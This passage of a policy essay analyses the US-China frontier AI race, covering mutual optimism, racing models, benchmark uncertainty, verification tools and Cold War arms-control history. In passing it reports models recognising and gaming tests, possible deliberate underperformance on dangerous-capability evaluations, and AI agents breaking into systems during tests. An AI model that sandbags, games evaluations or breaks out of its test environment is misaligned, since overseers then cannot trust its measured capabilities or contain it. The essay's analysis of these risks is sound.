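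Changes in behaviour would be more persuasive. A Chinese government that had decided to race would probably gather chips from competing companies into one project, stop those companies from publishing their strongest models, and put the work under the security services or the army. Moonshot held back the weights of K3.1 Pro in October, but a company can have ordinary commercial reasons for that. If the largest Chinese developers all stopped publishing within a few months of one another, that would be much harder to explain without a government order.

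## Allowing for uncertainty about what each side's systems can do

A government can only estimate its chance of winning the race to frontier AI, using what it knows about its own country's systems, what it can learn about its rival's, and a guess about how fast both will improve. If both governments overestimate their chances, they may continue a race that both would leave if they knew the facts.

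### How both sides can expect to win

Conflict researchers speak of mutual optimism when two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. He blamed much of this disagreement on irrational moods and on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked whether rational leaders could make the same mistake. Fighting wastes resources, so if both sides agree on who would probably win, some division of the prize should leave both better off than a war. Two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Rational leaders can therefore disagree about who would probably win only if one side has private information, which is something it knows about its own strength or intentions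 that the other cannot see.

Fearon argues that secrets alone don't explain a war, because each side knows the other has them and both could gain by comparing what they know. They fail to do so because each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide what it has if it relies on surprise. In Fearon's simple model, one state announces what it would fight for, and its rival then decides how much to take. If the rival took less from states that sounded tough, every state would sound tough, so the announcement would carry no information and the rival would ignore it.

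One of his cases is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 1. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But it could not correct the Russian mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

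Governments and companies have similar reasons to mislead others about AI capabilities. A country that appears far ahead may discourage its rival, and one that appears weak may avoid tighter export controls. Companies want investors to think they lead, but an American company lobbying for government help may want Congress to think China is close behind. Letting outsiders use a model is the most convincing way to prove it is good, but a rival can then train its own model on the answers.

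Analysts can also disagree simply because the subject is hard. Fearon finds this entirely plausible but leaves it out of his theory, which assumes perfect rationality. Such disagreement matters a good deal for AI, because well-informed researchers draw different conclusions from the same results. If Washington and Beijing told each other everything they knew, their estimates would probably move closer together but might still differ.

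*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's second reason for war is that states may not trust each other to keep a bargain, even when they agree about everything else. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to AI and gives more weight to the lack of trust.

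### What a shared estimate can change

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either side, and racing reduces a side's payoff by 20 whether it wins or loses. An agreement to hold back is worth 35 to each. A side that estimates its chance of winning at p expects a payoff of 100p − 20 from racing.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Value of racing to each | Value of the agreement to each | Result |
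|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 40 and 40 | 35 and 35 | Both race |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 30 and 30 | 35 and 35 | Both prefer the agreement |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 50 and 10 | 35 and 35 | The leader races |

The two estimates of 0.6 add up to 1.2, so at least one side is wrong. If reliable information led both to accept 0.5, both would prefer the agreement and recognise that the race had been deadlocked all along.

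If the information led both sides to accept that their chances were 0.7 and 0.3, the leader would learn that its chances were good and carry on. Better information reveals a deadlock only if one exists, so anyone who proposes sharing measurements to end the race has to accept that doing so might encourage the leader instead.

With these numbers, a side prefers racing when it puts its own chance of winning above 0.55. Two sides that share an estimate will therefore both prefer the agreement only if each has a chance between 0.45 and 0.55. If the agreement were worth 45 to each, the range would widen to between 0.35 and 0.65, so both could still prefer it when one side had a larger lead.

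An agreement can also settle an unequal race. When the two sides' chances of winning are 0.7 and 0.3, racing is worth 60 to them together and the agreement is worth 70. Terms that gave the leader 55 and the follower 15 would give each more than it expected from racing. But if each side puts its own chance at 0.6, together they expect 80 from racing, and no division of the 70 can satisfy both. In this example, mutual optimism is therefore a greater obstacle than inequality, provided that the follower is willing to sign as the weaker party.

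### Why frontier AI is hard to measure

Uncertainty can keep governments racing out of hope or fear. A government that hopes for a breakthrough raises its estimate of its own chances, while one that fears a rival's breakthrough may race because holding back looks dangerous.

Suppose both sides accept a chance of 0.5, but each thinks the other might sign the agreement, secretly keep racing and win, leaving it with nothing. If f is the probability of this, the agreement is worth 35(1 − f), which is less than the 30 from racing if f is above one in seven. A modest suspicion can therefore make racing the better choice even when the two sides agree on their chances. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known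 Germany would fail to build one.

Some of the uncertainty about AI comes from tests that have become too easy. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure how far its ability exceeds what the test requires. A second model with the same score looks equal even if one of the two is far stronger. This apparent equality gives the follower hope and may frighten the leader.

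Scores also depend on the software that testers put around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available as it works. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, but a government that wants to know what a rival could do might care more about the higher score. If it tests the rival's model with ordinary software, it may become too confident. Once it learns how much the software matters, it may worry that all its estimates of the rival are too low.

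METR tries to avoid the problem of fixed scores by estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But in June 2026 METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. METR had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. An American official who expects AI to take over research soon can cite the higher figure, and the same figure could alarm a Chinese official. Someone who doubts that it will take over research soon can cite the lower one.

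Outsiders can't test a model that its developer has not released. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by such a model. The manuscripts show that the model has unusual mathematical ability, but not how good it is at cyberattacks or AI research. American officials can at least ask the company. Unreleased American models mainly make Beijing fearful, but they are more likely to make officials in Washington hopeful, because those officials can suppose that the American lead is longer than is publicly known.

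Secret state programmes add to the fear on both sides, because each government has to guess what its rival is hiding. American analysts know that the Chinese army wants AI systems to speed up its decisions, but they don't know how well those systems work. Beijing has the same difficulty with classified American projects. The data centres that train the most capable models are hard to hide, but a smaller project that finds a new military use for an existing model could stay secret for longer.

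The largest unknown may be how much AI will improve if developers keep adding computing power. In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Sharing secrets wouldn't settle that disagreement, because nobody knows the answer. Because of this uncertainty, the country with the most chips can always treat a disappointing model as a reason to train a larger one, which gives it the most hope and gives its rival cause for fear.

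### When better information raises the risk

In two formal models, knowing more about each other often does not make rivals behave more safely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

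A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival builds a working AI gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The higher μ is, the more capability matters relative to neglecting safety, so a team can gain a lot by neglecting safety when μ is low.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

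| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether neglecting safety would help it. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When each team knows both its own capability and its rival's, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind.

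As capability becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability. Full information then becomes more dangerous than private information. When enmity (e) is 1, full information is never safer, but at lower levels of enmity it is safer when capability matters little.

The model leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it by giving a state the probability 1/(1 + e^(−mΔ)) of winning. Here Δ is the state's lead in score, m is the "decisiveness" of the race, and e is now the mathematical constant. If two states are equal and one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when m is 1, and to about 65% when m is 6.

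In this version, two states that know each other's capabilities are usually safer than two that know only their own. If they learn that they are far apart, the follower stops taking risks to catch up. If they learn that they are close and luck plays a large part, neglecting safety gains them too little to be worth the danger. The result reverses in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, where shared knowledge becomes more dangerous once m is above about 6.

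It is unclear whether the race to frontier AI is decisive or depends largely on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures and states see how effort turns into success. Developers have improved several generations of models by similar methods, which suggests high decisiveness, but the disagreement between Brundage and Kreps suggests that luck may still matter a great deal. Either way, officials who believe that a small lead will settle everything will behave as if the race were decisive.

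In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, which raises the risk whatever the states know about each other. Each state bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit, so both are less careful. This version is closer to the events of 2026, because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during tests, which a company can run whether or not it is winning.

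A race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. When the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When they are less hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, it holds back unless it catches up. By this reasoning, a China that learned it was six months behind might be more dangerous than one that learned it was level, but only if it saw an American victory as nearly catastrophic.

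These results seem to contradict the numerical example, in which learning that the chances were even made both sides prefer to hold back. But the example offers them an agreement, while the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can choose how carefully to race but can't agree to stop. Two governments that discover they are level may negotiate if an agreement is possible and speed up if it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information could play a different role where agreements are possible. *The IAEA Solution* models such an agreement, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In that model, when the rewards of coming first are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

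Kreps is more hopeful about information. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period when governments can't tell what their rivals have, because they will assume the worst and may be tempted to strike first. She would prefer AGI to arrive quickly and visibly. But she assumes that governments and competing companies can already follow each other's test results and use of computing power. If development became faster without becoming more visible, each government would have less time to find out what its rival had. Even with the visibility she wants, the models suggest that seeing how close they are could lead both sides to take more risks.

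### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, but the United States was ahead. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Bird and Bird trace the mistake to Soviet secrecy and deception, a shortage of intelligence, biased analysis and real Soviet achievements. The Soviet Union carried out the first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October.

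The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and accept his demands. But American officials could not see how many missiles he had and responded by building more of their own. Bird and Bird say Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

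The "gap" compared the number of missiles the United States planned to have with the number analysts thought the Soviet Union might build. In 1960 the CIA expected 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, the forecasts ran from 200 to 700. These agencies served the same government and interpreted the same small body of evidence, so private information can't explain most of the difference.

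A CIA paper from November 1968, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, says that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the shock of the Soviet successes and the public comparison of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The CIA had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison was misleading even if the analysts made every estimate honestly.

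Better intelligence corrected the mistake in stages. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful flight of the CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the range of uncertainty. Large parts of Siberia remained unexplored, however, and a 1961 document in the State Department's published records shows that estimates for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. CIA (1975) credits spies, intercepted communications and photographs with closing the information gap in late 1961.

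The intelligence agencies' new estimate of September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the number of Soviet ICBMs at between 10 and 25. Analysts now knew what to look for, because launch sites in the field closely resembled the installations at Soviet test ranges, and they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and put the number at about 50, still far below the 200 that the Air Force had forecast in 1960. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the true numbers for 1961 as 4 Soviet ICBMs and 40 American ones, so even the corrected estimate was too high.

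The earlier forecasts were wrong mainly about Soviet intentions. Because the Soviet Union had shown that it could build an ICBM, American analysts assumed that it would steadily deploy large numbers of its first model. By September 1961 they thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few, because the missile was too cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. An American official who assumes that China will race to superintelligence as soon as its companies can could be making the same mistake.

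Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true strength to the United States. That is possible, but the record after 1961 gives it little support. Bird and Bird say the new estimate gave Washington a basis for putting its weapons programmes in order in 1962 and 1963, and exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. It had learned that it was ahead, like the leader with a 0.7 chance in the numerical example, so it had no reason to think the race was deadlocked.

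The Soviet Union, which was behind, did not give up either. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts of Soviet forces in the 1960s tended to be too low, because analysts didn't realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. Satellite images of existing launchers could not show how many a government was willing to pay for.

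Satellites would show even less about AI because, as Kreps points out, much of the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show what the models inside can do. An AI developer can also change a model's capabilities overnight without moving any hardware, whereas a launcher that analysts found in September 1961 would still have had much the same capability in October.

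## Giving both sides information they can trust

American officials stopped believing in the missile gap because they trusted their own satellite photographs. They didn't have to take Moscow's word or convince Moscow of anything. Recognising a deadlock over frontier AI would be harder, because two rival governments would have to change their minds based on the same finding.

A finding can do that only if it meets four conditions:

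1. *Relevance*: it bears on whether the government can win.
2. *Source*: the government cannot dismiss it as the work of a rival or a lobby.
3. *Checking*: the government's own experts can test it, and it survives.
4. *Publicity*: both sides receive it at once and know that they have, so that it can become common knowledge.

CAISI publicly estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, but Beijing can easily dismiss that estimate because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues the chip controls. Washington can just as easily dismiss the 3 percent gap reported by China Daily, a state newspaper.

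Providing relevant information is harder than it looks. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian writes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. Some suspect China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, while others count Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier.

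Some of that suspicion is reasonable, since benchmarks miss things. But a government that can't say what result would change its mind is unlikely to change it when a result arrives. Before any joint measurement, each government's analysts could write down which results would raise or lower their estimate of their country's chance of winning. They wouldn't have to show the list to the other side.

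### Danger, relative position and the value of a lead

Governments can use findings about danger to learn what AI might do to everybody, and findings about relative position to learn who is ahead and by how much.

Governments can share findings about danger fairly easily, because neither loses much when the other learns that a model can deceive its testers. But these findings don't show whether either side can win, and a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may respond by speeding up. Findings about who is ahead are more relevant to that question, which is why governments guard them. Sharing them can also encourage the side that is ahead to keep racing, or lead two close rivals to take more risks.

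Governments could also learn more about what the winner could do with better AI, and for how long. Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat an AI-guided attempt to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. If both governments accepted this, they could agree that neither could win a decisive lead even if they disagreed about who was ahead, and neither would have to reveal how good its models were.

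### What the existing channels have produced

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a scientific source that China and the United States share. Governments asked for it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February with help from more than 100 experts. China was among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated advisers, but the United States nominated none and declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped to write it, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers. In its coverage, China Daily quoted Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, on the aim of building a shared evidence base.

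The Safety Report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI. One of its main findings is that testing models before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Bengio and colleagues say progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This summarises the evidence fairly but leaves open whether a six-month lead could become decisive.

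The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has a similar focus and more official standing. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. Two members are American and two are Chinese. All 40 serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026), and their first full report is due in 2027. Few channels could give findings more publicity. The panel presented its preliminary findings in Geneva in July, at a meeting to which the UN had convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

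Most of those findings concern danger and unequal access to AI. But the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also includes figures on relative position. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled the data on clusters, estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different.

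The panel cannot say much about a decisive lead, because the resolution that created it excludes military uses of AI. Its independence is also in dispute. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel will be useful only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. An American sceptic could point out that one Chinese member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, according to Fudan University's account of the panel.

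National institutes produce the best public information about where each side stands. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an earlier generation of DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed American models. In 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 with earlier frontier models from both countries. When it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI published its formula and scores, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out a mistake in its set-up, so Chinese experts can check that part of the work.

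Beijing can't check results such as V4 Pro's poor score on PortBench and has to trust the institute, which keeps that test private to stop developers from training on the answers.

Chinese testers are also at a disadvantage. American officials can download many of the best Chinese models and examine them without permission, but Chinese officials can usually use the best American models only as customers, with the safeguards on. No Chinese institute could have switched off the American models' safeguards, as UK AISI and CAISI did for their comparison with Kimi K3. Chinese researchers do test models from both countries, but mostly to see whether they are dangerous. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed Chinese and American systems against a set of "red lines" and judged that none had crossed them.

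Joint testing has so far been between allies. Britain and the United States tested K3 together, and no Chinese institute took part. China was also not a founder of the network of AI safety institutes that ten governments and the European Union's AI office were setting up in 2024. A Chinese partner might have drawn attention to different parts of the K3 results. K3 finished the simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. An American official can conclude that K3 is far less reliable, while a Chinese official can conclude that it is already able to do the whole task.

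Incident reports are almost entirely about danger. The United Nations panel lists public databases kept by the OECD and MIT, and an upcoming European Union requirement to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September would carry such reports directly, once the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. METR, which was outside OpenAI, could examine the agents' messages when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that a persuasive report needs outside investigators with similar access. American and Chinese investigators have not yet examined an incident together.

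Neither government has declared its AI computing capacity to the other or allowed inspections of it.

| Channel | Mainly about | Source both accept? | Can both check it? | Reaches both at once? | US and Chinese experts took part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Danger | Mostly, though Washington withheld support | Largely, through the research it cites | Yes | Yes |
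| UN scientific panel | Danger, with some figures on position | More in Beijing than in Washington | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Tests by national institutes | Position in the US, danger in China | No | In part | If published | Not together |
| Joint UK–US tests | Position | No | In part | Yes | Only the American side |
| Incident reports | Danger | Depends on the investigator | Rarely | Public databases do | Not together |
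| Declared and inspected computing | Position | Possibly, with inspectors from both | Possibly | Possibly | None exists |

American and Chinese experts have worked together only on findings about the dangers of AI. One side or its allies produced nearly all the detailed findings about how the two sides compare, and no official channel has studied how much a lead is worth.

Even if both sides accepted a measurement of the gap, they might still disagree about what explains it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report attributing much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Someone who believes this can accept that China is only six months behind and still expect it to fall further behind once extraction stops. Some of the evidence may be in the report's classified annex, which Beijing can't read or answer. A joint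 study would have to examine how China keeps up as well as how far behind it is.

### Why governments keep their strength secret

A government would have trouble proving its strength safely. If it demonstrates that its AI can break into a rival's network, the rival learns which flaws to repair. Explaining how it trained a model helps the rival train one too. Listing its data centres reveals targets for sabotage, and admitting a chip shortage reveals which exports the rival should block.

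In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can watch the distinctive facilities of a nuclear programme, but the same AI systems do civilian and military work, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This might help governments agree on how to use AI, but it wouldn't show them who was ahead.

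Tests are also much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have had the wrong software around it or have been holding back. The United Nations panel warns that people could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A country can therefore use tests to prove that its AI is at least as capable as it claims, but not that it is no more capable. This is a particular problem for China, which might want to convince Washington that it isn't about to build superintelligence.

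### Proving one thing without revealing the rest

Several techniques could limit what a government has to show.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. A developer runs a model's weights through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes it. Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, but inspectors can later use it to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the developer declared. This technology is mature and cheap, but it can't show that the developer declared its best model.

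Secure enclaves could let one side test the other's model without seeing it. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs encrypted programs and signs a statement of what it ran. The developer supplies the weights, the tester supplies the questions, and neither can read what the other put in. The non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, using a small public model in place of a secret one. Chips with enclaves are on sale, but they are not yet safe against a hostile state that controls the building they are in. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract its keys and forge the signed statements.

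A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of a sealed chip to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can prove, for example, that a secret model gave a particular answer to a particular question. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) showed that such a proof could be produced for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and a long cyber task can require thousands of steps, so proving a full evaluation this way is still a long way off.

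Other proposals would verify how computing power is used. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would keep a record of each large training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check the record.

Sampling makes this less intrusive than it sounds. If a fraction f of the chips did unrecorded work and inspectors examine a random sample of n chips, the chance of finding at least one that did is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips did unrecorded work, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance, whether the data centre holds 30,000 or 300,000. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which would be harder as China makes more of its own.

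Baker and colleagues reviewed these and other methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They concluded that states could eventually combine several independent checks, including devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers, but that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against serious attack.

Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem for decades. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that could examine a sealed container of weapons material and show only a red or green light. The three parties never used these instruments under an agreement, which suggests that good technology isn't enough when governments don't want the inspections.

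A cruder arrangement might be ready sooner. Experts from both countries could buy ordinary computers together, take them to a third country and disconnect them from any network. Each side would bring a model and a set of private tests. The two sides would publish only the scores and destroy the machines afterwards. Each developer would still have to take its weights abroad, which American companies would probably refuse to do with their best models but might agree to do with a year-old model. Testing older models would give both governments a shared measure of what those models could do, and some practice at testing together.

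### The Geneva experts, 1958

Before their diplomats began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union asked scientists whether anyone could police one. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out the answer. Underground tests were the hardest to police, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph.

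The Americans at first wanted about 650 monitoring posts, and the Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110. They settled on 160 to 170 on land and about ten on ships. They agreed that if inspectors also visited the sites of some doubtful events, this network would have a good chance of identifying underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban the day after the conference ended, and talks began on 31 October.

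The finding met most of the conditions. Both sides had produced, checked and announced it. But nearly all the direct evidence about underground explosions came from one American test, Rainier, in 1957. The United States held more underground tests in October 1958, and their signals were weaker and harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. American scientists now thought the network would perform only as well at 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at five.

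American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959. The Soviet side refused to discuss it for most of the year and treated it as an attempt to back out. Their suspicion was understandable, because the data came from American tests that Soviet scientists hadn't observed, and it implied more inspections on Soviet territory. Some of the American scientists who pressed the point, notably Edward Teller, also opposed a ban.

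Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle an explosion, perhaps by a factor of 300, by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, checked the calculation, found it sound and had to present it to the Soviet experts himself. A second group of experts met in Geneva at the end of 1959 and couldn't agree. Eisenhower accused the Soviet members of following political instructions.

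The new data was largely right, so the lesson is about how the experts worked in 1958 rather than about one side corrupting the science. They gave a firm number based on one explosion, with no agreed way of revising it. They also left the governments to decide how much risk of cheating was acceptable, and when the number changed, each government argued for the number that suited its own view of that risk. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect with its own equipment, and left out underground tests.

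AI measurements are at least as likely to change, as they did when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026. If Washington and Beijing had just endorsed the old index, one of them would have suspected a trick. A joint measurement would last longer if both sides contributed tests, published a range instead of a single number, and agreed in advance when to repeat it. The International AI Safety Report already does something like the last of these, with updates between editions. In a November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) and colleagues, including the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, covered new safeguards.

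### Missile defence, 1967–1972

Soviet leaders at first thought defending cities against missiles was obviously good. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued that if one side built defences, the other would add enough missiles to overwhelm them, and both would end up poorer and no safer. Kosygin angrily rejected this and said defence was moral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with at most 100 interceptors per site.

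American scientists had been making McNamara's argument to Soviet colleagues since at least January 1964, when Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented it at a Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting of scientists. A smaller Soviet-American group organised by Paul Doty of Harvard went on discussing it for years. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the leadership to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped change Soviet policy, partly because a few well-placed scientists could reach the leaders of a centralised government.

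Other explanations for Moscow's willingness to negotiate don't depend on conversations between scientists. The Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow, and its engineers were finding that it couldn't cope with missiles carrying several warheads or decoys. The United States was preparing to build its own system with better technology. In June 1968, days after the Senate voted to fund it, the Soviet foreign minister announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits. Henry Kissinger, who became national security adviser in 1969, credited the American programme with giving Moscow a reason to negotiate.

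The timing supports Kissinger's explanation, and Moscow gave up little by signing the treaty because its system had only 64 interceptors. But fear of American technology could also have led Moscow to build faster. The scientists' argument explained why a limit would be better than a competition and gave Soviet officials reasons they could defend at home. Contacts probably made the change easier and perhaps earlier, without being enough to cause it.

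This information lasted longer than the Geneva number partly because it concerned the value of a lead, so the two sides didn't have to agree on whose radar was better. Soviet engineers could also test it against their own missiles and failing system, without trusting American data. Explaining it also required few secrets. Bethe and Richard Garwin described in *Scientific American* in March 1968 how cheap decoys could defeat an expensive defence, and anyone in Moscow could read the article.

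The American and Soviet governments still guarded their numbers. During the arms talks that began in 1969, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. The Americans knew things about Soviet forces that some Soviet diplomats didn't. A finding about AI could likewise reach both governments without reaching the people who would have to act on it, so it matters who delivers it.

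AI scientists may also find it harder to persuade governments than the physicists did. Eoin McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that they are more closely tied to commercial interests than nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes. An official in either country may wonder whether a researcher from a leading company is warning of a real danger or trying to protect the company's market.

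The nearest equivalent for AI would be a study of whether a six-month or two-year lead could let one country disarm the other. American and Chinese experts could agree on the question and the assumptions. Each group could then test the conclusion at home against its own submarines, missiles and networks, and tell the other only whether it held. Either government might lie about the result, but each would at least have checked for itself.

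Such a study would have a weaker basis than the argument about missile defence, because physicists in 1968 understood how a decoy fools a radar, and nobody knows what methods a superintelligence might find. An official who expected a superintelligence to find new methods could reasonably reject the study's conclusion. The experts would therefore have to state which AI capabilities would change their answer, so that both governments could watch for them.

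## Choosing a mediator and a message

Even if American and Chinese experts agreed on what an AI lead is worth, someone would still have to explain their finding to the two countries' leaders, and the leaders would have to believe that person. In many wars, this has been the job of a mediator, a third party that helps rivals communicate, proposes terms, or uses its own leverage on them.

### What mediators do

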